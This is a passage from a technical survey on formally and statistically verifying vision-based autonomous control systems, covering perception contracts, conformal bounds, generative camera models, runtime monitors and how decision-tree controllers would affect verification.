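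Conformal prediction requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. The new run has to be like another draw from the process that produced the calibration runs, which is a strong requirement for a machine that operates outside a laboratory.

The bound can fail when the scene changes. If all the calibration runs were in dry weather, the guarantee doesn't cover fog. Adding some foggy runs only partly solves this, because the guarantee then applies to the mixture of weather in the data. If 5% of the calibration runs were foggy, a 95% guarantee could hold even if the bound failed in every foggy run.

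Changing the controller can also invalidate the bound on perception error, even if the camera, the network and the road stay the same. This matters for distillation because a tree doesn't drive exactly like its teacher. If the teacher keeps the car in the middle of the lane but the tree drifts towards the edge, the camera records views that rarely occur in the teacher's runs, and the perception module may be much less accurate on them. Errors measured while the teacher was driving therefore can't provide the bound for the tree.

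As with DAgger, the calibration data have to come from the student's own runs, so engineers have to calibrate with the final tree. Anyone who repairs the tree after a failed proof, as Bastani and colleagues did in toy Pong, has to collect new calibration runs before using a conformal bound again.

A normal closed-loop proof covers every state in the initial set, while a conformal guarantee covers a start drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A system can therefore satisfy the conformal guarantee and still fail every time from some rare starting position.

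A contract that held for every state and all permitted conditions would avoid these problems, because it would apply to any tree that stays within the region and to every starting state there. The guarantee from conformal prediction is easier to obtain because it is weaker.

### A Markov chain built from the network's mistakes

A perception contract treats all errors within the limit alike, however rare they are. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes into account how often each error occurs. Its example is TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images.

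The method divides each quantity into a small number of classes and runs the network on labelled images (11,108 in this case). A confusion matrix records how often the network assigns images from each true class to each estimated class. For example, if the aircraft is left of the centre line in 1,000 images, and the network classifies 950 as "left", 40 as "centre" and 10 as "right", the probabilities are 95%, 4% and 1%.

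Combining these probabilities with the controller and the dynamics gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. PRISM can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway. A tree would fit into this model easily, because it maps each estimated class to one action. A confusion matrix could in principle also add the perception errors missing from the drone team's PRISM model.

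The main weakness is that the chain draws each step's error independently. In the example, the probability of mistaking left for right five times in a row is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. But if a reflection on the runway causes the mistake, the network may repeat it in every frame until the aircraft has passed the reflection. The chain can then greatly underestimate the danger.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by building a separate model of perception for each environmental condition. This captures errors that persist because of darkness, for example, but not errors that last for a few seconds within one condition. The probabilities in both methods also come from test images, so they depend on how well those images represent actual use.

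### Distilling a controller only for the proof

The methods so far keep the tree and add a model of perception. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) instead runs the system with the original image controller and distills that controller into simpler ones only to obtain a proof.

Geng and colleagues proceed in these steps:

1. Record the image controller at work, along with the true state for each image.
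2. Train one or more small neural networks to choose the same actions from the true state.
3. Compute the reachable states for the small networks.
4. Use conformal prediction to bound how far the image controller's behaviour can differ from theirs.
5. Enlarge the reachable states by this bound and check whether the system still reaches its goal.

They measure the difference in two ways. The first is the greatest distance between the two systems' states at the same moment when both start from the same state. The second is the greatest difference between their actions, which the verifier adds to the control input as an uncertainty.

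The drone study's bound on the original network was useless because it added up possible disagreements over every step. Geng and colleagues score whole runs, so small disagreements that the system recovers from don't accumulate. Their bound also includes perception errors without describing them, because the image controller acts on actual images in the calibration runs.

A tree could in principle replace the small networks, but the second measure would work badly. If a tree brakes one step later than the image controller, their actions differ completely for a moment, even though the car's path hardly changes. Geng and colleagues also train their networks to respond gradually to changes in the state, which keeps the reachable sets small, whereas a tree responds abruptly at its thresholds. The first measure doesn't depend on how either controller chooses its actions, so it seems better suited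 to trees.

The guarantee is statistical and depends on the same kind of exchangeability as other conformal bounds. Geng and colleagues also assume that each state always produces the same image, which excludes changes in lighting, although they tested how adding noise changes the results. They evaluated the method on three small simulated tasks with simple images (an inverted pendulum, Mountain Car and cart-pole).

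### Checking the contract while the system runs

Because no bound from data is certain, a deployed system should watch for violations of its contract. It can't do this directly, because checking whether an estimate lies in $E(x)$ requires the true state $x$. It can, however, work backwards from the estimate $\hat{x}$ to the set of true states that the contract allows:

$$E^{-1}(\hat{x}) = \{\, x : \hat{x} \in E(x) \,\}.$$

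*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns such sets from data and uses them for control. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a similar idea to make a vision-based cruise control more cautious. A neural network outputs a range of states that could be true given the current estimate. The system picks the riskiest, such as the one closest to the car ahead, and the controller acts as if it were the true state.

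Miao and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With exact inputs, the car was safe in all 54. When the same controllers used camera-based perception, the car was safe in all nine scenarios with clear skies, but perception errors alone made it fail in all 45 with fog and rain. The researchers had chosen the fog and rain to be extreme.

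The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish those scenarios. In the other 12, the learned set of possible states didn't always include the true one, so the contract was wrong. On test data, the set included the true state 91.2% of the time.

Their safety theorem also assumes that any action safe in the riskiest state is safe in the less risky ones. This makes sense for braking but is harder to satisfy for steering. If the car could be near either edge of the lane, steering away from one edge might take it over the other.

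A monitor can also use inverse sets to detect a broken contract. It can use the earlier estimates and the dynamics to predict the set of states the system could be in now, then compare this with the set of states that the current estimate allows. If the two sets don't overlap, either the contract or the model of the dynamics must be wrong.

For example, suppose a car moves at a known speed and its position estimate can be off by up to half a metre. If the contract holds, each new estimate can differ from the position predicted from the previous one by at most 1 metre, so a larger difference proves that the contract has been violated. A monitor that compares only successive estimates would miss an error that grows by 0.9 metres per step, even though the estimate would be 9 metres off after ten steps. A monitor that tracks every state consistent with all the estimates so far would detect this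 error after two steps.

Neither monitor can detect an error that is constant from the start. If the perception module always places the car 2 metres too far back, every estimate fits the previous ones. A car ahead that the detector never reports also goes unnoticed, because a series of images without a detected car is consistent with an empty road. Errors in the speed of other vehicles are also hard to detect, because their drivers could brake at any time and the monitor has to allow for many possible movements.

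A second sensor can expose some of these errors. If a camera and a radar each have a known error limit, and their distance estimates differ by more than the sum of the two limits, at least one has exceeded its limit. The comparison fails when both sensors are wrong in the same way, or when neither detects the object.

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe response. The landing aircraft in the study by Li and colleagues can abort its approach and try again, and a car might brake and pull over. But the tree may have acted on several wrong estimates before the alarm sounds. A proof that the response is safe therefore has to cover every state those actions could have led to, including states outside the reachable region in the original proof.

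## Verifying the camera model and the network together

For most neural networks, a perception contract has to come from test images. The alternative is to model the camera as a function that turns a state into an image. A verifier can then follow a set of states through the camera model, the perception network and the controller to the next states, computing the network's errors instead of assuming a limit on them.

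Let $\hat{c}(x,z)$ be the image model, where $x$ is the state and $z$ is a short list of numbers, called latents, that stand for everything else that changes the picture. With the perception module $g$ and a tree $T$, the verifier analyses

$$x' = f\big(x,\, T(g(\hat{c}(x,z)))\big) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

This is the deployed loop with $\hat{c}$ in place of the real camera $c$. The image model, perception network and controller now form one function with only a few inputs, regardless of how many pixels the image has, so the verifier can ignore most pixel patterns that no camera would record.

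Using the image model adds the assumption that, for every state $x$ and all permitted conditions $w$, some $z$ in $Z$ makes $\hat{c}(x,z)$ equal or close to $c(x,w)$. The difference needs a worst-case limit, which an average similarity over test images does not provide. If the nearest generated image is always within a distance $r$ of the real one, and the network's Lipschitz constant is $L$ (a change of 1 in the image changes its estimate by at most $L$), then the two estimates differ by at most $Lr$, and the verifier can allow for that.

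### A generated runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a taxiing aircraft like the one in the RoVer-CoRe case study, with a small perception network and a linear steering formula. The system shrinks the wing camera's colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 grey pixels, so the network receives 128 numbers.

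The image model is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). During training, a generator produces an image for a given state, while a second network learns to distinguish the generated images from the training images, which came from a flight simulator. Two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8, account for differences between images taken in the same state, for example at different points along the runway.

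*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes Katz and colleagues' analysis in detail. A full-size generator for this task has 2.76 million weights, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller one, with 232,000 weights, to imitate their original. The smaller generator and the perception network together form a single network that takes four inputs (two for the state and two latents) and returns the estimated position and heading. Katz and colleagues divided the starting states, up to 10 metres and 10 degrees either side of the centre line, into 16,384 cells and used standard verification tools to check whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

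The result covers only images that the small generator can produce, and it is hard to tell which real images those are. The latents have no physical meaning, so the range from −0.8 to 0.8 doesn't correspond to any known range of weather or lighting. The range may leave out images that the camera takes and include some that the camera never would.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) extends the approach by joining the dynamics to the networks and analysing several time steps at once, which keeps the reachable sets smaller. It also introduces a harder test problem, in which a car has to brake for an obstacle.

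### Images computed from geometry

When a scene consists of a few rigid parts, the camera model can be built from geometry instead of trained. Estornell and colleagues divide the image of a simulated system into parts and give each part a mask that marks its pixels and a rule for how it moves. In Acrobot, a pendulum with two linked arms, the first arm rotates by an angle $\theta_1$ about a fixed point. The second rotates by $\theta_2$ and shifts by $(r\cos\theta_1, r\sin\theta_1)$ to stay attached to the end of the first, where $r$ is the first arm's length in pixels.

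The verifier starts with a range of states and proceeds as follows:

1. Work out how far each part can rotate and shift within that range.
2. Bound every pixel of every part from above and below with linear functions of these movements.
3. Layer the parts over the background to get bounds on the whole image.
4. Carry the bounds through the controller and the dynamics to get a box of next states, and repeat from step 1.

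The experiments used Acrobot, cart-pole and a single pendulum, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The controllers were six-layer networks that map the image directly to an action. Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets for several time steps and compared them with sampled runs. They didn't prove a safety property, so they have no figure for the share of starting states that are safe.

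At the largest image size, bounding the images for one step took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for cart-pole and 26.2 for Acrobot. At that rate, a 200-step run of cart-pole would take almost an hour for a single starting box. The bounds also loosen with every step, and wider ranges take longer to process.

The bounds provably contain every image that the layered model can draw, which is a stronger guarantee than a GAN offers. The proof does not cover a real camera, which also records shadows, reflections and objects that have no mask. The experiments varied only the positions of the parts, not the brightness or contrast, and included no camera images. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would need further guarantees.

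#### A camera model without training

Santa Cruz and colleagues use geometry to get the error bound for flat objects such as signs and runway markings. Their image model has the structure of a neural network, but every weight comes from the camera's specifications and the object's dimensions. It projects the corners of each polygon in the object onto the image, then turns on every pixel inside a projected polygon. The output is a black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels.

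They use this model to train a perception network, with four convolutional layers and three ordinary ones, that estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to the object. They then bound its error by

$$(\delta + \eta)(L_c L_g + 1) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on a grid of test poses, $\eta$ is the grid spacing, and $L_c$ and $L_g$ are the Lipschitz constants of the image model and the perception network. The remaining term, $\delta$, is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image.

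For a slow-vehicle sign between 0.35 and 1.5 metres from the camera, the largest error on 1.58 million grid poses was 375 millimetres. With a spacing of 50 millimetres, $L_g = 0.165$, $L_c = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 434 millimetres. The median error in a test was 57 millimetres, so the bound is far above the error for typical images.

However, the theorem doesn't support this number, because $L_c$ can't be 1. A pixel in a black-and-white image is either on or off, so an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip it and change the image by 1. A function that jumps like this has no Lipschitz constant. The value $\delta = 0$ also comes only from comparing grid poses, and the paper explains that nearby poses must sometimes produce identical images. The large tests of the bound don't verify it for other poses either, because their poses came from the same grid.

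The argument looks repairable, but someone would have to prove that at most $k$ pixels flip between any pose and its nearest grid pose. The network's estimate would then change by at most $L_g\sqrt{k}$ between the two poses, and the total error would be at most $\varepsilon + \eta + L_g\sqrt{k}$. For $k = 10{,}000$, the last term would be 16.5 millimetres, compared with 8.3 in the published calculation.

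The same formula covers differences between the model and the real camera. If up to $n$ pixels differ from the ideal image, the bound grows by $L_g\sqrt{n}$. Santa Cruz and colleagues compared the model's output with images from an event-based camera, which registers changes in brightness, and found that the corners of the sign were up to about 3 pixels from their modeled positions. They measured only sample images, so the limit on $n$ remains an assumption. A large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting could alter more than $n$ pixels.

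The computing time depends mostly on the size of the grid. Drawing the sign takes 3.5 milliseconds per image, or about an hour and a half for the whole grid if the images are drawn one at a time. The runway markings have more corners and a larger grid, so they would take about 50 hours. A pose has six dimensions, so halving the grid spacing in all of them would multiply either total by 64.

This work doesn't include a controller or verify a closed loop. If its proof were repaired, its result would be a perception contract, which a verifier could use to check a tree without processing images. The tree would have to be safe despite position errors of more than 40 centimetres.

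### Learned image models without random noise

Most scenes are too complicated to build from polygons, so other researchers still train the image model but remove the GAN's unexplained latents. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove latents altogether, so their network generates exactly one image for each state.

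Geng and colleagues' model gives much tighter bounds than a GAN. On cart-pole, the gap between the verifier's best-case and worst-case results for the same boxes of starting states was 0.963 with the GAN and 0.014 with their model. The GAN's latents added background variation that didn't affect the controller but that the verifier had to account for.

The images are 96 by 96 pixels, in greyscale. Calculated from the published layer sizes, the image model has about 31,000 weights, and the controller, which maps the image directly to an action, has about 37,000. The verifier divides the starting states into cells and splits those it can't decide. It runs on an ordinary processor with a time limit. The table shows the share of starting states for which the verifier proved that the property holds or that it fails. The last column shows the average difference between the modelled system's states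 and the real ones, as a share of each variable's range.

| System | Property over 20 steps | Decided | Time limit | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | reaches the goal | 99.0% | 400 s | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | brings the angle to 0.15 radians or less | 95.7% | 400 s | 0.08% |
| Cart-pole | keeps the pole within 12° | 91.8% | 800 s | 0.80% |
| Braking car | stops within 3.5 m of the car ahead without hitting it | 44.5% | 800 s | 4.45% |

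These are short runs from limited sets of starting states. Twenty steps of cart-pole last 0.4 seconds, and the braking car starts between 6 and 8 metres from the car ahead.

Assuming one image per state is reasonable for the first three systems, because their simulators always render a given state the same way. A model without latents can't represent the same road in both sunshine and rain. Geng and colleagues expect the method to struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

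Their measure of closeness, the deviation in the table, is a statistic computed from 20 starting states per system. For the braking car, even the "real" images were approximate, because each step used the recorded frame whose distance was closest to the car's. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the modelled system. They leave a statistical bound on the deviation, similar to the one in *Bridging Dimensions*, for future work.

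#### Training for a particular controller

Geng and colleagues train their image model with more weight on the pixels that most influence the controller. They find these pixels by covering small patches of each training image and measuring how much the controller's action changes. A second training term penalises the image model when the controller reacts differently to the generated image and the real one.

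This second term reduced the average action error on MountainCar from 0.248 to 0.018. But giving it a very large weight raised the image error to between 3 and 11 times its original value, while the modelled runs still stayed close to the real ones. The image model was then fitting the controller instead of the camera. A different controller might react to pixels that the model draws badly, so anyone who replaces or repairs a controller has to check the image model again.

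#### The sun's height as a latent

Akinwande and colleagues keep latents but give them a physical meaning. Their main test is a version of Cai and colleagues' braking problem with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof therefore covers a range of conditions that people can understand, but it applies to the real camera only as far as the model reproduces that camera's images.

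The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 metres per second, and has to stop before reaching it. The image model has 28,591 weights. A perception network with 98,000 weights estimates the distance to the obstacle. A separate network uses this estimate and the car's exact speed to choose how hard to brake, 20 times per second for up to 11.9 seconds.

Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. They first simulated thousands of runs from each cell and marked the cell unsafe if they found a collision. For the remaining cells, they tried to prove safety by calculating forwards from the start and, where that failed, backwards from the collision. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues, who used grey images from a GAN.

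| Image model | Verified by | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Sun-altitude model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The large number of unsafe cells is a poor measure of the controller, because most of them fall where no controller could avoid the obstacle. At full braking, the car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs $v^2/15.86$ metres to stop from a speed $v$. A collision is therefore unavoidable from about 32% of the starting states.

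Akinwande and colleagues had analysed only three of the undecided cells in the last row. They estimate that analysing the rest would bring the total computing time to about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 days on a single GPU, even though the state has only two variables and the images are smaller than most icons. They also note that they haven't ruled out rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

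Completing the grey version is impressive, but the result covers a very narrow set of images. Its GAN has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and no known physical conditions correspond to that range.

The colour result has a clearer meaning. The proof allows any sequence of sun altitudes within the range, including the same one at every step. Unlike the confusion-matrix method, it therefore fully accounts for lighting errors that last for the whole run. But the camera model produces only one image for each combination of distance and sun altitude, so the proof does not cover rain, a dirty lens or an obstacle of another colour.

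Akinwande and colleagues compared their model's images with 2,487 frames from simulated runs that they had kept out of training. The root mean square error was 0.118, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The structural similarity was 0.823, where 1 means identical images, compared with 0.489 for an earlier GAN that generates colour images. The new model is clearly better, but both figures are averages and don't limit the error on the worst frame. All the frames came from one town in CARLA. They acknowledge that nothing formally guarantees how closely their model matches the camera it replaces.

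### What a tree would change

None of these studies put a decision tree in the loop. Two of their measurements suggest where the difficulty lies, but otherwise we can only reason about how a tree would affect the verification.

Akinwande and colleagues kept the image model and the braking controller fixed and changed only the perception network. In about 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the 98,000-weight network but only 10 with a 1.73-million-weight network of a different type. The larger network's distance estimates had an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the smaller one. Better perception can therefore make verification harder, and a simpler controller wouldn't remove that difficulty.

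Geng and colleagues measured how much of the excess in their reachable sets came from the image model and controller network together, rather than the dynamics. The share averaged between 67% and 78% across the four systems and was higher for larger boxes. Their controller reads images directly, so these results don't show how much a separate symbolic controller would contribute.

A tree could still make the joined function much smaller in some systems. The braking controller has two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, or about 122,000 weights. That is more than the perception network has and almost half of the total, yet the controller's only inputs are distance and speed, so a small tree might be able to replace it. In the taxiing aircraft, the controller is already a simple linear formula, so a tree would not make the function smaller.

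The main drawback of a tree is that its action jumps at a threshold. The methods described here rely heavily on splitting the states into smaller cells, because a smooth function varies less over a smaller cell. Suppose one controller increases braking gradually from zero to full as the estimated distance falls from 12.5 to 11.5 metres, while a tree brakes fully at 12 metres or less and not at all above that. The table shows the range of each controller's braking commands for two ranges of estimated distance.

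| Estimated distance | Gradual controller | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9 to 12.1 m | 40% to 60% | 0% or 100% |
| 11.99 to 12.01 m | 49% to 51% | 0% or 100% |

Smaller cells help the gradual controller but not the tree. If the verifier replaces the tree's two possible actions, 0% and 100%, with the whole range between them, the next box of states will be larger than necessary. The verifier can avoid this by following each leaf separately, as in reachability with a perception contract. The action within each branch is then exact, whereas the bounds on a neural controller are usually somewhat loose everywhere. But the number of branches can still grow near a threshold.

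The image model can help limit this growth. Tools like the ones these studies use can bound the distance estimate from below with a linear function of the state and the latents. If a leaf requires an estimate of at most 12 metres, that lower bound can't exceed 12 metres either. The verifier can use this linear inequality to remove part of the box before it follows the leaf. For example, if only low sun altitudes make the network underestimate the distance enough to reach the leaf, the branch might contain only those altitudes.

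A tree would also require changes to the method of Geng and colleagues. Their second training term relies on small changes in the image producing small changes in the action, but a tree's action usually doesn't change. Comparing the perception network's estimates for the generated and real images would avoid this. It would also make the image model independent of the tree, so engineers could repair the tree without retraining the image model. They would still need to check the image model in any new states the repaired tree reaches.

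Separating the perception network from the tree would also make failures easier to diagnose. If a simulated run ends in a collision, an engineer can repeat it with the true distance as the tree's input. If the car still crashes, either the tree is at fault or the car could not have stopped in time from its starting state, and the engineer can check which by calculating the stopping distance. If the car now stops in time, the distance estimates caused the crash, and the engineer has to improve the perception network or give the tree a larger safety margin.
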